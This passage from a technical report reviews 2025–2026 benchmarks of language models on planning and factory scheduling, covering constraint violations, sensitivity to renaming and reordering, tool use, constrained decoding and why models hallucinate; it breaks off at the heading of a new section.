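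*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers one possible explanation. It tested open models on 1,040 questions about parts of planning problems, and the pattern of right and wrong answers fits two separate abilities better than one. The first is judging whether a single action is allowed and what state it leads to, which improves with larger models and longer reasoning. The second is judging what can still be reached and what every successful plan must pass through. This ability barely improves with either, and strength in the first doesn't make up for weakness in it. Sokoban depends heavily on the second ability. However, the paper tested models with at most 27 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models, so applying its result to Gemini is speculative.

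Factories contain problems of both types. A line on which every product visits the same stations resembles Childsnack. The training factory from the first section is more like Sokoban because idle carriers get in the way, although a carrier on a ring can usually get unstuck. A score averaged over all eight domains is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model will plan for either type of problem.

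### Names without meaning

When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 tasks instead of 245, a 6% drop. GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152, DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, and GPT-4.1 from 20 to none. The best model thus depends on familiar words much less than the others do, but it wrote much longer reasoning on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (word fragments).

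Random names do not fully hide a well-known puzzle. Gemini's reasoning showed that it consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, so it may have drawn on solutions from its training data. It never recognised the other four domains. Gemini lost seven tasks in each group. It should have lost many more in the domains it didn't recognise if its score depended mostly on recognition, so recall of known puzzles probably explains little of its score.

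Replacing familiar names with meaningless ones can greatly reduce the performance of weaker models. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B on the same 40 small Blocksworld tasks five times, each time with more of the names replaced. The model solved 67.5% of the tasks with ordinary names and 40.0% when all the names were meaningless. It never declined to answer, and the extra failures were malformed actions or actions whose required conditions were not met. With only 40 tasks, the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Problem length is unlikely to explain it, because every task could be solved in ten steps or fewer.

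Misleading names can also make language models plan worse. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, chose replacement names meant to confuse a model, and success fell steeply for DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, even on easy tasks that a symbolic solver confirmed were still solvable. When asked to work out what the names stood for, DeepSeek-R1 mostly could, and it planned well again with its own translation. The model had enough information to understand the task but didn't use it while planning.

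Both studies appeared in autumn 2026 but used older models, so they don't show how the newest ones would perform. The question matters to a plant because its equipment often has codes for names. An engineer can, with little effort, add a description to each code before giving the problem to a model, but planning software doesn't need these descriptions.

### Shortest plans and uneven failures

Corrêa and colleagues accepted valid plans of any length. Gemini 3.1 Pro often solved Blocksworld problems by putting every block on the table and building the goal from scratch, which can take many unnecessary moves. In a factory, each unnecessary move occupies a machine or a carrier.

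In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld tasks of growing size and examined the length of its plans. In one series of 33 tasks, the towers became taller and more numerous, and the number of blocks to collect also rose. Gemini solved 16 of the tasks, each with the shortest possible plan. The planning program LAMA solved the seven smallest, one of them with a longer plan than necessary.

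That comparison favours the model in two ways. LAMA had only 60 seconds per task, against 30 minutes in the other study. The tasks also have a simple structure. Removing a block that covers a needed one takes two steps, and so does placing each needed block except the lowest. In the smallest task of the series, one needed block lies under seven others and the second lies under three, so the shortest plan has 2 × (7 + 3) + 2 = 22 steps. Bohnet and colleagues used this formula to calculate the length of every shortest plan in the series, and a short program written for such tasks could produce the plans themselves at any size. Gemini impressively found the method without help, but it beat a general-purpose planner on a problem that has a shortcut.

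When each tower held two needed blocks and the method no longer applied directly, Gemini found valid plans for 18 of 50 tasks, and only five of those plans were the shortest possible. LAMA solved the ten smallest of these tasks, and its plans were often longer than Gemini's.

For a plant, the pattern of failures may matter more than the number. LAMA solved the tasks in each series up to a certain size and none beyond it, so an engineer can find its limit and stay below it. Gemini failed on a task whose shortest plan has 502 steps but solved one with 536. In a series with increasingly tall towers, it failed at a height of about 170 blocks, succeeded at 190 and 210, and failed again at 230. When Bohnet and colleagues rewrote the tasks as abstract problems about graphs, Gemini solved the largest task of the first series, with 1,284 steps, but failed on the smallest, with 22. Gemini's success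 on a large problem is therefore weak evidence that it will solve a smaller one.

### The cost of a generated plan

The planners tested by Corrêa and colleagues had 8 GiB of memory, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB on graphics processors. Longer plans also require more reasoning. Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 47 tokens of reasoning for each step of the shortest possible plan. At that rate, a 1,000-step plan would take about 47,000 tokens before the model writes the plan itself.

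The models in the Vienna study took between 14 and 160 seconds per plan on average, on problems for which Fast Downward produced plans of about 40 steps. Server load distorted these times, and longer response times did not reliably produce better plans. The slowest model solved 51.6% of the problems, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 without its thinking mode solved 58.1% in less than a fifth of the time.

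A two-minute delay is harmless before a shift begins, but a plant that replans after every jam or breakdown would face it many times a day. Optimal planners can also be slow, as in the conveyor study. A fair comparison would use the planner the plant would actually run and include the time engineers need to write the PDDL model. The language models in these tests were given the PDDL model, so they saved no engineering work.

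### What would settle the matter for plants

GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks and GPT-5 solved 205, so the models of late 2026 would probably solve more than the 245 that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved. A higher total would still not show how well a model can plan for a plant, because the eight domains include no production line, durations or numerical limits.

A useful test would use a real plant's rules and equipment names, and include requests that have no valid plan. It would run each task many times, because one attempt can't show whether a model solves the task every time or only two times out of three. It would count invalid plans separately from missing ones. It would give the planning software and the model the same total time, including time spent preparing the problem.

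Tests need many more attempts than the existing studies made. If a method makes no error in n independent attempts, its true error rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. Gemini scored 45 out of 45 in Spanner, but its true error rate on tasks of that kind could still be more than 6%. To show that a model produces fewer than one invalid plan in 1,000, a plant would need about 3,000 attempts in a row without an error, and it would have to repeat them whenever the supplier changed the model.

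## How often do generated schedules break time, resource and numerical limits?

Three research groups have tested language models on the rules about time, shared resources and quantities that classical planning leaves out. Each group described problems in ordinary language, had models write the solutions without a solver, and ran a program that checked every hard constraint. The best model broke at least one hard constraint on 35% of the problems in one 2026 benchmark and 44% in the other. Results varied widely by kind of problem. In one of these benchmarks, the best model was almost perfect on job shops but failed on nearly all large projects.

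### Two hundred tasks in ten fields

Tso, Schmittou and colleagues (2026) built 200 tasks for *ConstraintBench* from ten fields of operations research, the mathematical study of decision-making. A language model wrote each scenario from a random combination of industry, company size, urgency and region. The researchers kept only tasks for which Gurobi, a commercial solver, found a solution and proved it optimal, so each has at least one valid solution and a known best result.

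The tested models received the description and the required answer format and had one turn to reply. They could not use a solver and got no feedback, but most had about 55,000 tokens for reasoning. A separate program checked each answer against every constraint, and an answer it couldn't read also counted as infeasible.

GPT-5.2-pro gave feasible answers on 65.0% of the tasks and GPT-5.2 on 64.0%. Claude Opus 4.5 and o4-mini both reached 50.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 49.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 44.5%. Opus 4.6 had 13 unreadable answers, probably because its reasoning used up the token limit. Excluding those tasks, its rate would be 52%.

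The table shows the seven fields closest to running a plant. Each model attempted 20 tasks per field. The gap is how much worse a feasible solution was than the best one.

| Field | Average feasibility | Lowest and highest model | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production mix: how much of each product to make | 83.3% | 65–95% | 0.03% |
| Job shop: start times and machines for each operation | 76.7% | 60–95% | 1.32% |
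| Shift scheduling: who works when | 70.8% | 55–85% | 0.00% |
| Vehicle routing: deliveries within time windows | 41.7% | 10–80% | 9.85% |
| Bin packing: items into containers | 26.7% | 5–70% | 0.00% |
| Project planning: start and finish of linked tasks | 8.3% | 0–25% | 4.35% |
| Crew assignment: hours of each worker on each task | 0.8% | 0–5% | 7.04% |

GPT-5.2-pro solved 19 of the 20 job-shop tasks, which is one of the better results and the most relevant to a factory. With so few tasks, its true success rate on problems of this kind could be from about 76% to 99%. Of the 92 valid job-shop schedules that the six models produced, 41 were within 0.1% of the shortest possible makespan, but 28 exceeded it by more than 5%.

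At the other extreme, the models produced one valid crew assignment in 120 attempts. They had to divide working hours among people so that every task got enough hours, nobody had too much or too little work, and everyone was qualified. Tso and colleagues explain that each rule is easy to satisfy alone, but satisfying all of them together is hard. Moving an hour from one task to another to fix a shortage can upset the balance between two workers.

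### What the invalid solutions got wrong

The checking program recorded 4,314 violations in the 1,200 attempts. Tso and colleagues sorted most of them by field and by type of error.

| Field | Violations | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Project planning | 1,412 | Tasks got fewer periods than they need |
| Crew assignment | 1,346 | Tasks got too few hours, or workloads were uneven |
| Bin packing | 691 | Items went into bins that don't exist |
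| Vehicle routing, investment portfolios and shift scheduling | 615 | Deliveries missed time windows, portfolios lacked a required share, or workers had too little rest |
| Facility location | 79 | Fixed costs went over the budget |
| Order fulfilment | 26 | Orders fell below a minimum quantity or ignored a condition on a supplier |
| Other | 145 | No common pattern |

These figures count broken rules, and one bad solution can break many. Failed project plans averaged about 13 violations each. The table therefore shows what kinds of error occur, but the feasibility rates better measure how often a model fails.

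Nearly two-thirds of the violations come from project planning and crew assignment. In project planning, all six models made tasks too short on almost every problem. Tso and colleagues conclude that the models misunderstood how durations work in this field. Because models from three suppliers made the same error, the prompt's wording may be partly responsible. For example, a four-period task that starts in period 3 occupies periods 3, 4, 5 and 6, so a model might give 6 as its finish. If the checker subtracts the start from the finish, it gets 3 and reports that the task is too short. This explanation is a guess, but it would fit a format that asks for start and finish periods. The 8.3% is therefore weak evidence about how well models plan projects. In a plant, such a misunderstanding would still make every schedule wrong, though one sentence in the prompt might correct it.

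The invented bins may have a similar explanation. For example, "b2-1" could be a model's name for the first copy of bin type b2. Whatever the cause, a program can catch this error by checking each name against a list of valid names. The equivalent error in a factory is assigning an operation to a machine that the plant doesn't have.

The missed time windows are closer to the difficulties of real schedules. In vehicle routing, the models built routes that visited every customer, but some deliveries arrived outside the promised window. In shift scheduling, they filled the shifts but gave some workers too little rest between shifts. In both cases, the models completed the main task but broke an additional rule. Industrial schedules have similar rules, such as a maximum wait before an oven or a limit on electrical power.

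Budget overruns were the mildest errors in the benchmark. In facility location, the models chose sensible sites but opened slightly too many, often exceeding the limit by a small amount. A reader would probably not notice, because each part of the plan looks reasonable and only the total is wrong. The 15 kW peak in the earlier example was this kind of error.

### Wrong totals

Tso and colleagues also compared the total that each model stated for its solution, such as cost or makespan, with the total they calculated from the solution. The two differed on 20 to 34 of the 200 tasks, depending on the model. Across all six models, they differed in 150 of 1,200 answers, or one in eight.

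The errors could be large. In one case GPT-5.2-pro produced a correct assignment but reported a total 2.3 times the true value. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes gave an investment return as a percentage where the task required a decimal, writing 105.7 for 0.1057. When Gemini's total was wrong, the median error was 20.9%, compared with 3.8% for o4-mini, the most accurate model by this measure.

Wrong totals matter most when software uses them to make decisions. A system that generates several schedules and keeps the one with the shortest reported makespan could pick a schedule because its makespan was understated. A short program can prevent this by calculating the makespan or energy use from the start times, but a person who reads only the model's summary doesn't have that check.

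### Larger problems from scheduling research

*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,132 problems from libraries that researchers use to test conventional scheduling methods, converted to text with fixed templates. Each model had one attempt at each problem. GPT-5.5 produced feasible schedules for 55.9% of the problems and Gemini 3 Flash for 29.5%. The average across all 13 models was 15.2%, but this includes several small models that a plant would be unlikely to use for scheduling.

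The collection contains 262 job shops, in which every job passes through the machines in a fixed order. GPT-5.5 produced valid schedules for 257 of them, including all 80 that the source library rates as hard. The largest have 100 jobs and 100 machines, or 10,000 operations. No other model exceeded 46% on the job shops, and seven of the 13 solved none.

Another 700 problems concern project scheduling. An activity may have to wait for several others, and it uses part of one or more shared resources, such as three workers from a team of ten. In single-mode problems, each activity has a fixed duration and fixed resource needs. In multi-mode problems, the planner also chooses among several ways to do an activity, such as quickly with many workers or slowly with few, and some supplies are used up. On single-mode problems, GPT-5.5's feasibility rate fell from 57% with 30 activities to 23% with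 60, and to 4% with 90 or 120. On multi-mode problems, it fell from 82% with 10 activities to 31% with 30.

GPT-5.5's success on job shops is less impressive than it first appears, because a valid job-shop schedule is easy to find if its length doesn't matter. The planner can run one operation at a time. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) points out that every solvable problem of these kinds has a valid schedule of this type. One of the published job shops has ten jobs and five machines. Running its 50 operations one after another takes 2,507 hours, while the best known schedule takes 590. The benchmark would count both schedules as feasible.

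Some of the valid schedules were very long. Across all problem types, GPT-5.5's median gap from the best known result was 10.5%, but its mean gap was 740.6%, so a minority of its schedules must have been many times longer than necessary. The small model Qwen 3.5 27B had a median gap of 395.8% on 300 job-shop and project problems, so its typical valid schedule took about five times as long as the best known one and would leave most of a plant's machines idle.

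GPT-5.5 returned an invalid schedule for 96% of the largest single-mode projects, even though a program of a few lines can always produce a valid one when the problem has no deadlines. The program only has to run the activities one at a time in an order that respects all predecessors. The model was told to minimise the makespan, which encourages overlapping activities, and the errors probably arose from those overlaps. A planner that checked its faster schedule and fell back on the one-at-a-time schedule when the check failed would have scored far higher.

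### The same problem in different words

Renaming a machine or reordering the rules does not change which schedules a solver accepts as valid. To test whether the same holds for language models, Sharma and Sharma wrote 470 of their problems in five versions with identical numbers and valid schedules. The first was plain, the second listed the constraints in a different order, and the third replaced the neutral names with a theme, so that jobs became film scenes or shipments. The fourth reworded the rules, and the fifth combined all three changes.

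The table compares feasibility for the plain version and for the one with all three changes.

| Problem type | GPT-5.5, plain | GPT-5.5, all changes | Average of 13 models, plain | Average, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job shop (100 problems) | 98.0% | 98.0% | 14.2% | 14.8% |
| Project, multi-mode (100) | 89.0% | 53.0% | 25.4% | 15.0% |
| Project, single-mode (100) | 82.0% | 20.0% | 12.3% | 3.8% |
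| Nurse rosters, first library (80) | 100.0% | 91.2% | 33.8% | 29.2% |
| Nurse rosters, second library (69) | 65.2% | 63.8% | 63.4% | 63.1% |
| University timetables (21) | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| All 470 | 84.0% | 61.5% | 26.1% | 21.5% |

GPT-5.5 solved 106 fewer problems after the changes, and 98 of those were project-scheduling problems. The share of single-mode projects it solved fell from 82% to 20%, although the projects had not changed. A plant that tested the model only on neatly formatted examples could therefore greatly overestimate its ability.

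Sharma and Sharma also measured the effect of each change separately. For each problem, they counted how many hard constraints a model broke per scheduled item and compared this with the figure for the plain version. Any rewriting might shift the result a little by chance, so they also produced several random variants of each change for 150 problems and used the differences between variants to measure noise.

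Reordering the constraints had the clearest effect, changing the results of five models by more than the noise: Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.3, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4. For Llama 4 Maverick, the typical change was 0.116 violations per scheduled item, or about one violation for every nine items. The changes went in both directions, so a model could do better on some problems and worse on others while its average hardly moved. New themes and new sentences mostly had effects no larger than the noise. Sensitivity to order matters in a plant because the order of a job list often depends on how someone last sorted a database.

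Reordering alone produced a typical change of zero for GPT-5.5, and the noise was also zero, but the published figures show only that at least three-quarters of the problems were unaffected. The 106 problems it lost with all three changes are 23% of the total, so a single change could cause a loss of nearly that size in the remaining quarter without showing up in these figures. The results show that the three changes together harm GPT-5.5's performance on projects, but not whether one change causes most of the harm or whether the changes matter only in combination.

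### Adding constraints step by step

An earlier benchmark, *R-ConstraintBench* (Jain and Wetter, 2025), measured how the feasibility of generated schedules falls as a problem gains constraints. It has 200 levels of project-scheduling problems, with ten problems per level. A problem at level 50 has 50 rules about which task must precede which. One group of problems contains only these ordering rules. Another also has periods when a resource is unavailable, earliest start times, deadlines and pairs of tasks that must not overlap. A further group uses the same kinds of rules in a scenario about moving server racks from one data centre to another.

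Nine models each had one attempt per problem and no tools. A solver had confirmed that every problem had a valid schedule, and any valid schedule counted, however long. The table gives the first level at which fewer than seven of a model's ten schedules were valid. The ordering-rules column covers problems with five layers of tasks.

| Model | Ordering rules only | All types of rule | Data-centre move |
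|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | above 200 | above 200 | 95 |
| o3 | above 200 | above 200 | 49 |
| Grok 4 | above 200 | 40 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 199 | 50 | 50 |
| o4-mini | 100 | 25 | 16 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 39 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 1 | 1 |

The strongest models of 2025 could put almost any number of tasks in a valid order, which agrees with the later results on classical planning. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse when resources, deadlines and forbidden overlaps were added. Jain and Wetter conclude that the main difficulty is the interaction between types of rules.

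The sample problem for the data-centre move shows such an interaction with only two racks, which share a forklift and a transport convoy. The forklift must take rack 2 out first, because that task has a deadline at minute 52 and rack 1 would occupy the forklift until minute 67. Both racks are ready to travel by minute 86. The convoy is available from minute 88 to minute 169 and then out of service until minute 203. Moving rack 1 takes 33 minutes and moving rack 2 takes 58, so only one trip fits into the first 81-minute window. Sending rack 2 first satisfies every rule. Sending rack 1 first, because its trip is shorter, breaks no rule at minute 88, but rack 2 then arrives at minute 261 and its installation ends at minute 302, two minutes after the deadline.

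The levels in the table are approximate because each level has only ten problems. A model that solved 90% of problems at every level would still, by chance, solve fewer than seven out of ten at about one level in 78. The harder problems must also contain more tasks, since twelve tasks form only 66 pairs and can't have 200 separate ordering rules. Part of the decline may therefore come from the larger number of tasks.

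A score that covers all 200 levels and gives more weight to the harder ones is less affected by chance. On this scale from 0 to 1, o3 had the best score on the abstract problems with all types of rule, at 0.931, but scored 0.214 on the data-centre move, which has the same kinds of rule. GPT-5's score fell from 0.924 to 0.661, while Grok 4's rose from 0.183 to 0.483.

Models also differed in the rules they broke. Tasks that started before a required predecessor had finished made up 93.7% of o3's errors and 68.4% of GPT-5's. These shares may partly reflect the ordering-only problems, where no other error is possible. Nearly half the errors of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were forbidden overlaps. Exceeded capacity and work during an outage never made up more than 11.2% of any model's errors. Jain and Wetter suggest choosing a model whose strengths match the rules that matter most in an operation.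 That would be difficult, since the rankings changed when the abstract tasks were replaced with racks and forklifts.

### How far the test conditions explain the failures

These benchmarks restricted the models in ways that a plant would not. Some of the restrictions clearly matter, and the limit on reasoning is probably the most important. Claude Opus 4.6 produced valid schedules for 80% of the job shops in ConstraintBench and for none of the 262 in SCHEDBench. Many of the SCHEDBench job shops are probably larger, but the settings also differed. Tso and colleagues turned on extended reasoning for ConstraintBench, while Sharma and Sharma ran SCHEDBench with default settings and told the models to output only the schedule. GPT-5.4 also solved none of the SCHEDBench job shops, but GPT-5.5, released seven weeks later, solved 98%. An increase that large probably reflects different default settings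 as well as a better model.

The 15.2% average in SCHEDBench is therefore a poor estimate of what the same models could achieve with careful use. Even with a large reasoning budget, however, the best model in ConstraintBench failed on 35% of the tasks.

Another objection is that the models had no tools, although engineers would normally let a model run code. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of tools on 329 combinatorial puzzles, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The set includes only puzzles that at least one leading model had failed, so the scores are lower than on ordinary puzzles. GPT-5.5 was correct on 66.9% without tools and on 80.9% when it could run Python with solvers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 18.5% to 70.5%. Sonnet ran without extended reasoning, and Pati and colleagues conclude that tools can partly replace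 such reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained less than two percentage points, and GPT-OSS-120B lost three.

Tools thus help some models greatly. But a model that runs a solver no longer generates the schedule directly, so this improvement is an argument for solver-backed planning. Tso and colleagues agree that stating the problem formally and running a solver is more reliable for most applications, and they say their benchmark is not a recommendation to generate plans directly.

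About 31% of the puzzles had no solution, and the correct answer was to say so. The scheduling benchmarks leave out such cases. Sonnet 4.6 without tools recognised only 16.8% of the impossible puzzles, and it would have scored higher overall by calling every puzzle impossible. Plants also receive impossible requests, such as the 2 mm drilling depth in the Hamburg test.

The models also received only text, whereas human planners often work with charts, but this seems to matter less. *VLM Fine-Tuning for End-to-End Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) trained a model on both pictures and text descriptions of the problems. It produced feasible solutions at mostly similar rates to a model trained on text alone, and its solutions were somewhat closer to the best ones. On the flow shop problem, in which all jobs visit the machines in the same order, the two models performed equally well.

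Each model also had only one attempt per problem. Tso and colleagues repeated 20 tasks and got identical answers, so more attempts under the same settings would have changed little. Settings that allow more variation could produce a valid schedule on a later attempt, but identifying it would require a checker.

### Models released since GPT-5.5

There seem to be no comparable scheduling results yet for the strongest models released since GPT-5.5, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. These models would probably score higher, given how quickly earlier models improved. The evidence on newer models comes from related tasks and is mixed.

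*ASTOR* (2026) compared direct answers with generated code on constrained problems, and reran its nurse-rostering test on the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. Direct answers satisfied 31.8% of the hard constraints in nurse rostering, while code written by the model satisfied all of them. On a travel-planning benchmark, direct answers satisfied 99.0%, slightly more than the code did. These percentages are shares of individual constraints, so they are not comparable with feasibility rates. Gemini 3.8 Flash is one of Google's faster, cheaper models, so the result is a poor guide to how the strongest models perform.

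*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on controlling robot arms. The model understood the tasks well and chose sensible intermediate goals, but it often failed to anticipate that one action would make the next impossible. In one test, it had to put a bowl in a drawer. It opened the drawer first, which blocked its way to the bowl. This resembles the convoy that leaves with the wrong rack, although the robot test is difficult partly because it requires judging physical space.

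Tools also help the newest models. In *The Endless Exam* (2026), which asks for mathematical constructions, access to code and the web improved the overall scores of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5.

### A test on a plant's own constraints

None of these benchmarks can replace a test with a plant's own rules. The job shops in SCHEDBench have no deadlines, maximum waits or power limits, and the data-centre problems are synthetic. The requirements from the previous section, such as repeated runs and requests without a solution, also apply to a plant's test, and schedules with times and quantities need several more.

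The test problems must include constraints that exclude the easy answer. In the example with the drill, the glue station and the oven, finishing part A before starting part B takes 32 minutes and breaks no rule, so a test would accept that schedule unless it also set a deadline, such as delivery by minute 30. The test should also compare the model with a solver and with a simple program that takes jobs in order of urgency, both using the same data. The model adds something only if it does better than the simple program.

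The model should run with the same reasoning settings and tools as in the plant. The test team should give it each day's orders several times, changing the sequence of the jobs and rules and using both the codes and the everyday names of the machines. They should calculate every makespan, power peak and buffer level from the start times and ignore the model's reported totals. The prompt must also define details such as whether a finish time belongs to the operation or to the next one. Otherwise, the test will mainly measure misunderstandings of the kind that may have affected project planning in ConstraintBench.

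Different versions of the same day's orders are not independent attempts, so the 3,000 attempts needed to show that fewer than one schedule in 1,000 is invalid would require 3,000 different sets of orders. A plant that makes a new schedule for each of three shifts a day would need almost three years of records, or realistic variations on a smaller number. A much smaller test could rule a model out. If its true failure rate were near the 35% in ConstraintBench, ten sets of orders would reveal at least one invalid schedule almost 99% of the time.

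## Is the weakness built into how language models work?

Newer models will probably lower many of these failure rates. Whether a good enough model could make a solver or a checker unnecessary depends on which errors come from how language models generate text and which come from the limits of today's models.

### One token at a time

A language model writes a schedule as a sequence of tokens. At each step it processes the whole text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then samples one token according to these probabilities, or picks the most likely one, and adds it to the text.

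In the earlier example with the drill, the glue station and the oven, suppose the model has already written that part B drills from minute 4 to 9 and that part A leaves the glue station at minute 7. It must now write when A enters the oven. The token "7" is likely, because the oven is empty and an operation usually starts when the previous one ends, but the power cap makes 9 the correct answer. To get 9, the model has to find which stations are running at minute 7, add up their power and compare the total with the cap. The text contains every number it needs, but nothing in the procedure makes the model do this calculation, and the software would add either number to the text.

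The model can do such work either inside the network, during the calculation for a single token, or in the text itself, where a reasoning model can write out the sum and use the result in later tokens.

Writing out intermediate steps can greatly improve a model's ability to track changes. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) gave models a series of rearrangements of five items and asked for the final order, a task similar to tracking which carrier is on which conveyor segment. After only two rearrangements, a model with 27 billion parameters mostly copied the latest rearrangement and answered 3 of 100 cases correctly without visible steps. When it wrote out intermediate steps, it answered 96 of 100 correctly.

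Theory gives a reason to expect language models to have trouble when they don't write out their steps. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers. If a widely believed conjecture holds, a transformer that calculates with limited precision cannot track rearrangements of five items over arbitrarily long inputs in a single pass. Writing out steps removes this limit because the amount of calculation then grows with the text. Lee cautions that the theory concerns unlimited lengths and does not explain errors on short inputs. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) found that models trained on such rearrangements develop internal mechanisms for tracking them. But in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026), transformers still failed when the task was presented as the printed output of a running program, while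 another type of network succeeded.

### What a solver does with a bad choice

A solver also builds a schedule piece by piece, but it tests each piece against the rules before it continues. Suppose both parts in the example must be finished by minute 30. The five "or" rules allow 32 combinations of choices. If the solver first tries curing A before drilling B, A cannot leave the oven before minute 17. At the earliest, B can then start drilling at minute 17, enter the oven at 24 and finish at 32. This misses the deadline whatever the solver decides about the other four rules, so the solver discards the 16 combinations that include this choice.

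A reasoning model can also write that an option fails and try another, and this often works. However, the rejection is itself generated text, so the model may omit it, get it wrong, or later return to the option it rejected.

Software can reject invalid choices while the model is generating a schedule. In *Transformer-Based Flow Shop Scheduling Using MILP-Generated Training Data*, Wallrath (2026) trained a small transformer on 40,000 schedules for eight jobs, four machines and three groups of workers. Each of its 152 tokens names a job, a machine and a group of workers. Before every step, a program blocks tokens that would repeat an operation, skip a machine or use an unqualified group. Every output is therefore a valid schedule, even if the network has learned little. A simulator, not the network, calculates the start times afterwards. The network's schedules were shorter than those of a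 genetic algorithm and one simple heuristic, but longer than those of an exact solver and another heuristic.

This works because every partial schedule in Wallrath's workshop has a valid completion, which is no longer true once there is a maximum wait. Gluing part B from minute 9 to 11 breaks no rule when the program allows it, but if A then occupies the oven until minute 19, B misses its 3-minute limit whatever comes next. The program would have to undo earlier tokens, as a solver does with earlier choices.

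### A valid form with false content

Many suppliers use the same blocking technique to force answers into a fixed format. *ExtractBench* (2026) describes how the supplier converts a description of the format, called a schema, into a grammar that limits which tokens the model can choose at each step. This works for the limited purpose of enforcing a format. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reported that a new model with this feature matched complex schemas in every test, compared with fewer than 40% for an earlier model without it.

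According to OpenAI's documentation, *Structured Outputs* prevents errors such as missing fields and values outside a fixed list. A plant could therefore allow only the names of its own machines, which would prevent errors like the invented bins in ConstraintBench. But "oven, start 7" and "oven, start 9" have the same form, so the feature would accept both, even if only one start time is feasible.

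Tests on function calls show that correct formatting does not guarantee correct content. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), two model families produced correctly formatted calls every time without schema enforcement, and adding it changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points. For a third model, Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised the share of correctly formatted calls by 15.5 points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) scored format and content separately and found 13 content errors after ignoring differences in capitalization, spacing and punctuation.

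Enforcement also has practical limits. In *ExtractBench*, every supplier rejected a résumé schema when asked to enforce it, although models had filled in the same schema validly in 26 of 42 attempts without enforcement. A detailed plant description might run into the same limits.

In *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore treat form and feasibility as separate problems. A grammar keeps the model from naming items that don't exist, and a repair program turns any invalid solution into a valid one. They prove that the result always satisfies the constraints, provided a repair program exists that can fix any input. Such a program is easy to write for an ordinary job shop, where running the operations one after another is always valid. With deadlines and maximum waits, the repair program would have to solve the original scheduling problem.

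### Why models invent things

An invented machine is a hallucination, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain hallucinations statistically. They first consider a base model, which has learned from a large body of text but has had no further training. They compare producing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Anyone can turn a generator into a judge by accepting the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. Generating must therefore be at least as hard as judging, and they prove that

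generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − (valid answers ÷ invalid answers) − δ

The ratio is small when there are many possible wrong answers. δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in its training data, and normal training keeps δ small.

The weakness is clearest with facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Equipment codes are similar, because you can't tell from one pump's code whether the plant has another pump. If a plant wasn't in the training data, a model planning from memory can only guess or answer "I don't know."

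Planning prompts normally list the equipment, however, so an invented machine contradicts the prompt. Kalai et al. give letter counting as an example of this kind of error. Asked how many times D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted correctly. They attribute DeepSeek-V3's mistake mainly to a poor model rather than missing knowledge, so better models can avoid errors of this type.

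They also reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answered only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate. They argue that models still hallucinate partly because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds t. The penalty is 9 points at t = 0.9 and 999 points at t = 0.999. The planning benchmarks discussed earlier have no such penalty.

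### Writing the totals into the schedule

If the text is the safest place for a model to keep track of a plant's state, training can make it write the state down. In *ACCORD*, Abgaryan, Cazenave and Harutyunyan (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to add running totals to its answers. When it packs a container, each line gives the new weight and compares it with the limit, as in "13+4=17<=20". When it schedules a job shop, each line adds the operation's duration to its start time.

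In a test on 500 route-planning problems, 71.4% of the solutions were feasible with running totals, compared with 1.6% with a plain list. The model and training were otherwise the same. The gain for job shops was smaller, at about 7 percentage points.

The format of the job-shop lines may explain part of the difference. In one example, job 1 finishes an operation at minute 287 and next needs machine 2, which has been free since minute 205. The correct start is the later of the two times, and the line reads "287+82 -> 369". The line shows the addition, but the model still has to compare the two times inside the network, and that comparison decides whether the schedule is valid.

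Nothing prevents the model from writing a wrong sum or placing "<=20" after 23. Abgaryan and colleagues generated 60 solutions per problem, used a program to discard the infeasible ones, and kept the best of the rest. Their format makes valid schedules much more likely, but the program is still needed to identify them.

### The compounding argument

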